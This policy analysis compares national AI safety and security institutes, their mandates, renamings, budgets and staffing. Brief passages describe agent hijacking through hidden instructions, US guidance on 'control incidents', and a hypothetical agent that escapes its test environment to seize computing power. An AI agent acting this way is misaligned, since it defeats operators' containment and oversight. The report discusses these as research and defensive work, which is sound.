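SEPIA, the project on product security, shows how the model works. ANSSI has led it since 2025, Inria and LNE take part, and the partners draw on specialised security-testing centres and the defence ministry's AI agency. They are compiling a list of known attacks on AI systems and ways to limit the damage. They then plan to develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, for outside auditors to carry out. No single French body would have all the expertise needed, so sharing the project makes sense.

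The roadmap is broader than the British institute's work. INESIA covers any AI system the AI Act regulates, including ones far from the frontier, and it is supposed to help the authorities apply the law. Much of its useful work may therefore be on ordinary products.

INESIA still has a lot to build for frontier models. Its members want to provide a counterweight to developers' own risk assessments by identifying useful research, judging which safeguards work and assembling test data. LeMagIT writes that outsiders generally have to rely on developers' views of the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is slightly too pessimistic, since the UK institute has published its own cyber results, but it fairly describes what France could check by itself. The roadmap has no public dates for its most important products.

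The French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) calls INESIA "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe). The UK had announced its institute 14 months earlier, so this can only be true of the EU, and even there the AI Office already had a safety unit.

### Advantages and weaknesses

A government can set up a coordination network quickly because it doesn't have to find a building, hire a team or pass a law. It also saves money, at least at first, because the partners already pay for their staff and equipment. Most importantly, it gets expertise that would take years to build. By the time INESIA opened, LNE had evaluated AI systems for more than 15 years, according to LNE (2025). A new institute would have struggled to hire people with that much experience, and hiring them from LNE would only have moved the expertise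 from one body to another.

The main weakness of a coordinating institute is that it doesn't control the people who do the work. If a developer offered France two weeks with an unreleased model, INESIA's officials would have to ask ANSSI and Inria to release people, and either could reply that its staff were busy. The UK institute's director could move testers from another project that day. A body without legal personality also can't sign the confidentiality agreement in its own name, so a ministry or one of the members would presumably have to sign it, and might then be unable to share what it learned with the others.

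At a press conference in late 2026, Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, called model evaluation a lasting priority, but he also listed AI for industry and AI that uses fewer resources (Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* (2026)). He argued that Inria needs its own tests because developers will only want to talk to evaluators who have something to offer them. If he is right, the coordinator can't obtain access through diplomacy alone and needs at least one partner that has built tests developers find useful.

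Responsibility is also unclear. If the library for testing detectors is late, the fault could lie with ANSSI, with PEReN, with Viginum (the agency against foreign online interference, which is helping them) or with the two supervisors who set the project. The supervisors may want different things. If INESIA found a serious flaw in a French company's model, the DGE might worry about the company's sales and the SGDSN about who would exploit it. There is no public rule for deciding between them.

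The same division is visible abroad. On 17 July 2026, French and German officials met in Bonn and agreed to cooperate more closely on evaluating advanced models. INESIA took part alongside the DGE and the SGDSN. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) notes that the declaration named no operational projects or funding. It also calls INESIA a "future" institute, almost 18 months after its launch. This may be a mix-up with the German institute, which had not yet formally opened, though INESIA's lack of its own staff makes the mistake easier.

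### India's hub and spokes

India announced its AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, the day before INESIA's launch, and also chose to build it from existing institutions. Its hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, and its spokes are mostly universities and research institutes. In 2025 the mission invited academic institutions to apply to join.

India's hub-and-spoke model is more flexible than the French one. INESIA, the French institute, has four fixed members, all public bodies with national roles, while India can add members such as a university that specialises in Tamil speech recognition. But if the hub pays the spokes for particular projects, the Indian institute will have the same trouble responding quickly as Canada's grant programme.

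The spokes may spend little time on frontier models. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that Indian discussions were mostly about AI's effects on fields such as health, education and agriculture, although participants also accepted that safety mattered. Someone who looks only for tests of the newest American models could miss most of what such an institute does.

### How far is the Chinese state involved?

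China has had two bodies of this kind. The older one, the Chinese AI Safety Network, brought together several Chinese organisations that work on AI safety. Ziosi and colleagues described it in 2024 as an equivalent of a safety institute, but Araujo and colleagues were sceptical. They found relatively little government involvement and no public news of anything the network had done. Its website existed only in English in September 2024, which suggests it was mainly for foreigners. They couldn't tell whether the members would have done the projects on the website without the network.

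That last doubt applies to every coordination network, including INESIA. ANSSI would probably have published its cyber risk document without a national institute.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has a stronger claim to state backing. It appeared at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Some translations of its name also call it a network, so it is easy to confuse with the older body. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it in Paris as China's counterpart to the safety institutes.

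The involvement of a ministry's own research institute is probably the best evidence, because such an institute would be unlikely to join a body claiming to represent China abroad if its ministry objected. Fu's role is further evidence, although she no longer held government office. The other members' public funding is much weaker evidence, because most leading Chinese universities receive state money whatever they work on.

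All this suggests that the Chinese state approved of the association at its launch, which no one could say with confidence about the older network. It doesn't show that the state directs the association. A government order giving the association tasks, a budget or the right to call on its members' testers would be much stronger evidence of that. Without such an order, it is best to treat the association as a voice for Chinese experts that the government tolerates and probably supports, and to assess its members' testing capacity separately.

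### Whose staff count?

Anyone who wants to put INESIA in a table of institutes has to decide whether the partners' staff belong to it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In the example, five officials at the DGE and SGDSN coordinate the institute, and 120 people at the four partners work on evaluating AI (60 at Inria, 30 at LNE, 20 at ANSSI and 10 at PEReN). Those 120 people spend an average of a fifth of their time on the roadmap's projects.

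| What the observer counts | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People INESIA employs in its own name | 0 | Inferred from its lack of legal personality in 2025 |
| The coordinating officials | 5 people | Assumed |
| The officials and the partners' time on INESIA projects | 29 full-time equivalents | Assumed: 5 + (120 × 0.2) |
| The officials and all partner staff who work on AI evaluation | 125 people | Assumed: 5 + 120 |

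One observer could report that France's institute has five staff, and another that it is 25 times as large, depending on whether they count only the central office or also the bodies it coordinates. These numbers are illustrative, but the real ratio would probably also be large, because the model is meant to keep the central office small.

Spending is just as hard to measure. If we also assume that each person costs €80,000 a year, the officials cost €0.4 million a year and the wider group costs €10 million. Inria's €13.5 million is a real figure, but it presumably covers several years, so it can't simply be added to these annual costs. Some of it may also pay the same Inria researchers, in which case adding it would count them twice.

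Counts of output can differ even more, depending on whether they include the work of member bodies. Ten days after INESIA opened, LNE reported that it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, so nearly all of them predate the institute. They also include tests of image processing and robots, which are weak evidence of whether France could test a frontier model. Counting them all as INESIA's would make France seem to have done nearly 40 times as many evaluations as the US centre had by May 2026.

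Counting only INESIA's secretariat would wrongly imply that France had almost nobody who could test an AI system, but counting every partner employee would overstate its capacity, because INESIA can't assign work to most of them. Counting partner employees also makes comparisons unfair unless the same is done for other countries. If ANSSI's testers count for France, those at the National Cyber Security Centre should count for Britain. The problem is milder for Japan's institute, which coordinates many bodies but also has its own staff.

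The third number, the time that partners have committed to the institute's projects, is probably the most useful. INESIA could publish it fairly easily by asking each member how many full-time equivalents it has on each of the 11 projects. INESIA should also report how many of those people it could move to an urgent test without asking their employer, even if the number is zero.

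## What did the turn toward security in 2025 change?

Classifying an institute by its main work helps only if that work stays roughly the same. In 2025 the UK institute, the US centre and the International Network dropped "safety" from their names, and more changes followed in 2026.

| Date | Body | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
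| June 2025 | US centre | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| December 2025 | International Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| May 2026 | NIST's consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |
| 2026 | Canadian institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute |
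| Autumn 2026 | US centre | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

After the UK and US institutes changed their names in 2025, the UK institute kept most of its tasks, while the US centre gained several that have more to do with competition than with security.

### The UK institute

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

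The work on crime was the main addition. The institute would run a new criminal misuse team with the Home office, the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. One of the team's subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, as DIGIT reported, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Some of these links already existed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community", and access to that community had been one of the original reasons for creating the institute.

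The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a statement in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* describes the older "safety" remit as wider, with room for misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society.

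Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. He had an obvious reason to reassure people, but the institute's later work mostly supports his claim. Five months later it launched the Alignment Project, which addresses a classic AI safety topic that has little to do with criminals or hostile states. The institute also still studies how models manipulate people, so it hasn't abandoned social harms entirely.

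The UK institute's current mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the UK government's page *AI Security Institute*. This is at least as broad as the old mission of minimising surprise, and it doesn't mention security. The same page now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, so the institute has changed hosts since 2025. There is no sign that its tasks changed with the move.

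If the work was mostly the same, the new name was probably meant in part for a political audience. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth, then argued that none of it was possible without dealing with the risks. The press release on the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. "Security" may have been an easier word than "safety" for a government that wanted to promote AI and keep testing it.

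### The US centre

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

His statement gave the centre tasks well beyond testing for dangerous capabilities. The centre was to track how widely people were adopting foreign AI systems and how the United States was doing in international competition. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task closer to trade policy than to safety or security.

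Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He didn't forbid work on other risks, but the word "demonstrable" probably discourages work on risks that are still hypothetical, including some ways people could lose control of AI.

The White House went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It wanted NIST to remove misinformation and climate change from its AI risk framework, as well as diversity, equity and inclusion. It also called for research on a different kind of bias, whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, according to slides from NIST.

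Even work on misinformation didn't stop completely. One of the renamed consortium's task groups works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American spy agencies. The group studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Its purpose is to help intelligence analysts use these models, so its work would be of limited help to someone who wanted to know whether chatbots mislead voters.

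"Turn toward security" describes the American change poorly, because only two of the five focus areas the centre listed in March 2026 were about security: deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The other three were spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its adoption abroad and tracking competition with China.

Much of the old work continued. The centre stayed in NIST and kept testing models under agreements with developers. It had run a joint test with the UK institute before either changed its name, and NIST lists another joint exercise after both had. In January 2025 it published early experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It later built a system that searches for the most effective attacks and measures how much effort they take. The centre now uses this system for a new purpose,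 comparing American and Chinese models.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a reaction welcoming the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That describes the testing fairly, but it leaves out the tasks on competition and foreign regulation.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

The centre's third name came from a change in government vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, although the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

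NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified the following afternoon and uses the new term. A Reuters report used the centre's new name on 12 October. No official announcement gives an exact day for the renaming, so the best estimate is between 29 September and 12 October.

The mandate barely changed. The six tasks NIST now lists are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the partner on standards, while the current one mentions only NIST staff. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, and a narrower definition could still change what the centre covers.

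The more important change in 2026 was in who directs the centre, and it started months before the new name. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. The Information, a technology news site, reported both steps, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

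The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that officials from the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026; fuller version in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. An observer who followed only the names and the published mandate would have missed this change.

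Meanwhile, a safety problem returned, now described as a security problem. On 16 October the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to.

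Safety and security are now hard to separate, at least for AI agents. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent breaks out of its test environment to get more computing power. AI safety researchers have worried about this kind of failure for years, and it isn't a conventional security incident because nobody has attacked the company. But the remedies come largely from cybersecurity, such as monitoring, collecting evidence, shutting the agent down and checking the containment before restarting it.

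### The International Network

The Network confirmed its new name at its San Diego meeting in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety" without adding "security". The announcement named no new defence or intelligence partners and no risks that members would stop studying.

The new name describes what the Network was already doing, since its main published work had been joint tests and discussions of how to run them. The ten governments may also have found it easier to agree on, because a government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still support better measurement. But outsiders can no longer tell from the name which risks the members want to measure. Canada adopted the same wording for its own institute, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

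### What later institutes took from the change

France had chosen a name with "security" in it two weeks before Kyle's announcement, so Britain didn't start the trend by itself. Later governments chose different names, which are a poor guide to what their institutes do.

Germany's institute has the closest link to security policy, because the National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create it. Its main goal is to assess how advanced AI models affect German cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The industry association Bitkom wants it to follow the British model as closely as possible, with internationally recognized experts, salaries outside the normal public pay scales, secure facilities and political support at the highest level.

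These are requests for capacity, and a virtual institute with borrowed staff has met few of them so far. The name doesn't make clear what the institute will do either, because the German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, and English accounts use both. The work divided between its two agencies also covers both meanings.

Malaysia has used both labels at once. When it launched its AI action plan for 2026 to 2030, it announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute that would assess systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and support standards and compliance with regulation. It also set up AI Malaysia Berhad, a company under the digital ministry that coordinates AI policy across the government, and gave it the role of national AI Security Institute.

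On paper, the Malaysian body with "safety" in its name would do the testing that the AI *Security* Institute does in Britain, while the body with the security role looks more like a coordinator. It isn't clear how the two will divide the work or whether they will share staff. Anyone compiling an international table by searching for both labels could easily count Malaysia twice.

Australia used "safety" in its institute's name, even though it announced the institute after Britain and the United States had dropped the word from theirs. Its planned tests and its intelligence partner give it about as much security content as the British institute, and their lists of subjects would be hard to tell apart without the names.

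### Did the turn narrow the field?

Critics of the British change accepted that governments have to deal with threats to national security, but objected to what the government had left out. One critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. He also pointed to AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, and argued that the government had previously promised the institute would tackle a wider range of harms.

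Hogarth replied that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" and that it had built its team to evaluate serious risks to the public. If so, the new name only made an existing priority clearer. This is plausible because the first institutes covered only advanced AI, and the UK institute was recruiting people who could test frontier models. Whether a bank's lending software discriminates depends mostly on the bank's data and how the bank uses the software, so a financial regulator is probably better placed to find out than an expert in cyber ranges.

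But this defence only works if another body takes on the excluded subjects. Otherwise the government as a whole covers fewer risks, even though the institute has a clearer mandate. The defence also depends on social harms and severe misuse being easy to separate. A model that is unusually good at persuading people could enable fraud, threaten an election and produce ordinary misinformation, and the same experiment might be relevant to all three.

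The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, raised a different objection in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses of their own. On this view, an institute meant to find problems with AI could end up helping the armed forces adopt it. The partnership alone is weak evidence of that, because a defence laboratory can also help test whether a model is too unreliable for military use.

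On balance, the British change seems to have sharpened the institute's focus more than it narrowed its work. Critics don't seem to have pointed to a bias team that closed or a project that the institute cancelled in February 2025, which would be their strongest evidence. The institute mainly gave up work that it might have done later.

The case that the turn toward security narrowed the field is stronger in the United States. Companies in many industries use NIST's risk framework, including for systems much less advanced than frontier models. Removing references to misinformation from the framework could affect much more than the work of one small testing centre. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also argues that the administration now treats model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this approach overshadows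 consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### Breaks in the figures

Changes like these make it risky to compare an institute with its own past. For example, a hypothetical institute has 100 staff, 70 working on severe misuse and 30 on social harms. After a change of mandate, it has 110 staff, all working on severe misuse.

| Staff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 110 | +10% |
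| Severe misuse | 70 | 110 | +57% |
| Social harms | 30 | 0 | −100% |

The institute has greatly expanded one kind of work and ended another, so the 10% growth in the total is almost useless to someone who cares about either.

Output counts have the same problem. In May 2026, NIST reported that the US centre had completed about 40 evaluations, but it didn't break them down by date or purpose. If the centre completes another 40 under its current mandate, a larger share may be meant to measure competition with China, so the doubled total wouldn't show that the centre had done twice as much to find dangerous capabilities.

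Moving staff or whole institutes between departments can also make a country's spending or staffing appear to change when it hasn't. Someone who tracked the UK institute through the technology department's accounts might see its spending fall to nothing after the move to the Cabinet Office. If three officials leave the US centre's payroll for the White House but keep doing the same job, the centre's headcount falls by three while the government's capacity stays the same.

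When an institute changes its mandate, the best solution is probably to sort its staff and projects by both the old and the new categories for at least one year, as statistical offices do with their figures when they change a definition. Readers could then see how much of the change is real. No institute seems to have done this. Without such figures, the safest approach is to mark a break at each change of mandate and compare only tasks that continued across it, such as cyber tests. A change of name alone, like the American one in autumn 2026, doesn't need a break.

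### Work that outsiders can't count

Closer ties to defence and intelligence agencies also mean more of an institute's work may be secret. The US centre's published mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements of May 2026 also allow classified ones. The taskforce it chairs passes findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. If the NSA runs a classified test with two of the centre's staff, outsiders won't know the test happened or which body to credit for it.

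Publication can also stop for other reasons. The Associated Press reported that the US centre "has stopped publishing its research", and that Congress started asking in August why the centre's reports on how safely AI systems perform had stopped. The first claim is too broad, since the centre published its guidance on control incidents in October. It had also completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. But a halt in evaluation reports would remove outsiders' main evidence of what the centre does.

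Such a halt has at least two possible explanations, which are hard to tell apart from outside. The centre may be testing as much as before and sending the results to the White House and the intelligence agencies. Or it may be doing less. It has lost staff, one director lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

Unclassified work can be kept secret too. When NIST renamed its consortium, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had never shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. A consortium that writes measurement standards has few obvious reasons to hide its minutes, so this may be habit.

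These gaps bias comparisons against institutes with close links to intelligence agencies. A standards body that publishes everything will look more productive than an evaluator that can publish only a tenth of its work. It would be equally wrong to assume that an institute that publishes nothing must be doing impressive work. The number of published reports is best treated as a minimum, since the true total is unknown.

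Institutes could narrow the gap without revealing anything dangerous by publishing yearly totals of their evaluations by subject, including classified ones, and how many took place before a model's release. The British and American governments have already given rough totals of models tested or evaluations completed, so such totals can't be too sensitive to publish in principle. A legislative committee with security clearance could check the published totals against the secret records and say publicly whether they are accurate.

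## Do budgets, staff numbers and outputs mean the same thing across types?

Budgets, staff numbers and outputs mean different things for different types of institute. A research-funding programme's budget is close to a direct measure of how much research it can fund, but a coordination network can have almost no budget and still draw on a hundred specialists paid by other organisations. Even for a single institute, two documents can give different figures for the same year.

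### Budgets and staff by institute

The UK institute has the largest known budget. In June 2025 the British government set aside £240 million for it as part of a £2 billion AI package, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the package runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the UK institute in October 2026, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists the money in the Budget that followed. Neither gives the period it covers, although the Treasury does specify three years for the AI Economics Institute's extra £23 million. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the earlier money, the UK institute's budget would average £90 million a year. If it covers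 only the last three, the budget would be £100 million in each of those years. If the government spends it all in one year, the budget would reach £180 million and then fall back to £60 million.

The British science department, DSIT (2026), says in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. This figure excludes policy and administrative staff, so the total must be higher.

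The US centre's budget is much smaller, and Congress sets it one year at a time. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026, Congress assigned "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to increase both amounts, treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

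NIST's own figures are each $1 million higher. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) starts from $11.0 million for the centre, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives $56.0 million for all of the agency's AI work. The reason isn't obvious, but the centre may also have had a small base budget, since Congress described the $10 million as money to "expand on" NIST's AI efforts.

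The figures for most other institutes are older or less complete. Those for the EU and Singapore come from 2024 think tank reports rather than budget documents.

| Institute | Money | Period | What it covers | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £240m | 2026–27 to 2029–30, about £60m a year | The institute | Over 100 technical staff, 2025–26 | Civil Service World; Highways Magazine; DSIT |
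| UK institute, new money | £120m | Announced October 2026, no period given | Testing, research and technical standards | No separate figure | HM Treasury |
| US centre | Up to $10m, or $11.0m in NIST's slides | Fiscal year 2026, annual | The centre without NIST's other AI work | None confirmed | Federal Budget IQ; Gates and Szakal |
| All NIST AI work | At least $55m, or $56.0m in NIST's submission | Fiscal year 2026, annual | The centre and other NIST AI work | 82 full-time equivalents, 2026 | Federal Budget IQ; NIST |
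| Canadian institute | C$50m | 2024 to 2029, one-off | CIFAR's grants, NRC projects and a government office | None confirmed | CFG; ISED |
| Canadian institute, new money | C$50m | Promised June 2026, period not confirmed | Research, tracking risks and evaluating models | No separate figure | ISED |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | Initial budget, 2024 | The whole Office, including its regulatory work | About 50 expected in the safety unit, autumn 2024 | CFG; CSIS |
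| Japan's institute | ¥8.8bn | One-off supplementary budget | Strengthening the institute, including its ability to test models | About 30 full-time and part-time, March 2026 | Japan's Cabinet Office; J-AISI |
| Singapore's institute | S$50m | One-off set-up grant, 2022 | The university centre, two years before it became the safety institute | None confirmed | CFG |
| France's institute | €13.5m | Launched September 2026, probably for several years | An Inria research programme, not the institute's own budget | None of its own known | LaLIST |
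| Germany's institute | None confirmed | | | On loan from two agencies | Pralle and colleagues |
| South Korean, Australian and Indian institutes | None confirmed | | | None confirmed | |

The amounts in this table are a poor basis for ranking institutes because they cover different periods and purposes. The EU's €46.5 million was start-up money for an entire regulator, while the US centre's $10 million is annual funding. Canada's original C$50 million works out at C$10 million a year.

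The table also leaves out requests and bills, because many never become budgets. In 2024 CSIS noted that the government had requested an increase of $47.7 million for the US centre and related AI work, but the centre's own budget stayed at $10 million in 2025 and 2026. The White House has requested $28.0 million for the centre in 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

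The 2027 request could easily have the same outcome. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The Senate's version of the relevant bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November.

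### Is the UK institute eight times as large as the US centre?

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the US centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. The £60 million average gives the same ratio, since it converts to about $80 million. This uses a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026), which converted £120 million to $161 million. Some comparisons instead put the UK institute's budget at about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million.

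| UK institute's yearly budget | Compared with the US centre ($10m) | Compared with all NIST AI work ($55m) |
|---|---|---|
| £60m (about $80m) | 8 times | 1.5 times |
| £66m (about $88m) | 8.8 times | 1.6 times |
| £90m (about $121m), if the new £120m covers four years | 12 times | 2.2 times |

Choosing between £60 million and £66 million matters much less than deciding which programmes and parent-agency funds to count in the budget.

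The narrow boundary, which puts the US centre's budget at $10 million, is best for comparing how much each government gives the body that tests frontier models. By that measure, Britain gives eight times as much as the US. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference in testing, because the British budget also pays for research grants and the US centre can use testers from other agencies, whose salaries aren't part of its $10 million.

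The $55 million figure is better for asking how much the United States spends on AI measurement and standards, since other parts of NIST do much of that work. A comparable British figure should include whatever the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, spends on AI, as well as the UK institute's spending. The 1.6 figure compares all of NIST's AI work with the UK institute alone, so it is a poor guide to how the two countries' testing compares.

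An estimate of what a government spends on protecting the country from AI risks has to include even more programmes. HM Treasury's October 2026 package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Adding the UK institute's £120 million brings the total to £415 million, of which the institute gets 29%. The equivalent US total would include work at defence, energy and intelligence agencies, and some of that spending is probably secret.

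Including the host agency's other AI work also changes how fast a budget seems to grow. The 2027 request would give NIST another $17 million for AI, all of it for the US centre. The centre's budget would rise by 155%, but NIST's total for AI would rise by only 30%, because its other AI work would stay at $45 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, including some of its cybersecurity research. The centre relies partly on NIST's specialists, so it could have fewer experts to consult even as its own budget more than doubles.

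### Why two think tanks disagreed in 2024

In autumn 2024, CSIS found "strong similarities in funding and staff size" among the established institutes. A few weeks earlier, CFG had looked at many of the same institutes and listed funding disparities among its key findings, warning that they might affect the institutes' influence and capabilities.

CSIS and CFG disagreed partly about how to treat the UK. CSIS described the typical institute, with a budget of around $10 million and 20 to 30 staff, and called the British budget of about £50 million ($65 million) a year an outlier, while CFG compared the extremes. If four institutes have $10 million each and a fifth has $65 million, the median is $10 million and the largest budget is 6.5 times the smallest. It would be fair to call these budgets either similar with one exception or very unequal.

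The other part was the periods the figures covered. CFG compared the UK's initial investment of £100 million with one year of American funding. At CSIS's exchange rate, that is a ratio of 13 to 1, twice the ratio between the annual budgets. CFG's table lists the British figure as £100 million with "funding secured until 2030". A reader could take that to mean £100 million for the whole period, which would be less than £20 million a year. But according to CFG's text, the government had promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 yearly funding until 2030.

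Canada's budget is hard to compare with others without knowing the period it covers. CSIS reported that the government had pledged C$50 million, about US$36 million, but didn't know over how many years. CFG reported that the pledge covered five years, which makes it about US$7 million a year, slightly below the typical figure. If the whole amount were treated as a one-year budget, Canada would have been one of the richest members of the International Network.

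CSIS's claim that staff sizes were comparable was weaker than its claim about money. CSIS based it partly on private conversations, and made it despite expecting the EU's safety unit to have about 50 people, roughly twice as many as the established institutes. The claim is also out of date, because the UK institute now has over 100 technical staff, while Japan's had about 30 staff of all kinds in March 2026.

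CFG's conclusion was the better guide to which institutes could lead the Network, and CSIS's was reasonable for deciding whether most members could share the Network's work fairly evenly. Neither conclusion was good evidence of what the institutes could do. If two institutes have $10 million each, but one tests models and the other writes guidelines, their budgets don't show which could assess a new model sooner.

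### Which indicators track capacity?

The ratings below are judgements about how closely each indicator follows an institute's ability to do its main work.

| Indicator | In-house evaluator | Standards and measurement body | Research-funding programme | Coordination network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Partly | Poorly | Well | Poorly |
| Technical staff | Well | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Computing power | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |
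| Models tested | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Publications | Poorly | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Access agreements | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Legal powers | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

A coordination network such as France's scores low on budget, staff numbers and outputs, because none of these indicators measures how much time its partners' staff have committed to its projects.

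**Budget** is most useful as a measure of funders, because giving out money is most of what they do. But it measures how much a funder can award, which may be more than it has awarded so far. CIFAR had committed only a little over C$4 million of its C$27 million by March 2026.

An evaluator can pay for staff and equipment, but it can't buy a developer's agreement to share an unreleased model. It may also struggle to hire. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He still thought the US centre would benefit from more resources, and he is probably right, since higher salaries would help it recruit.

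Budget is a poor indicator for a standards body because the host and outside volunteers do much of the work. A budget can also stay the same while an institute changes a lot. The US centre's budget was $10 million in each of three fiscal years, and in that time the centre got a new mandate, signed agreements with three more developers and changed directors several times.

The number of technical staff is probably the best single indicator for an evaluator, because they build the tests, understand the results and can't be replaced quickly. Their salaries may be only a small part of the budget. A hundred people at £145,000, the highest salary the UK institute pays below its senior leadership, would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and other employment costs, about a quarter of a £60 million budget. Much of the rest presumably pays for grants, computing, secure facilities and other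 staff, so doubling the budget wouldn't necessarily double the testing team.

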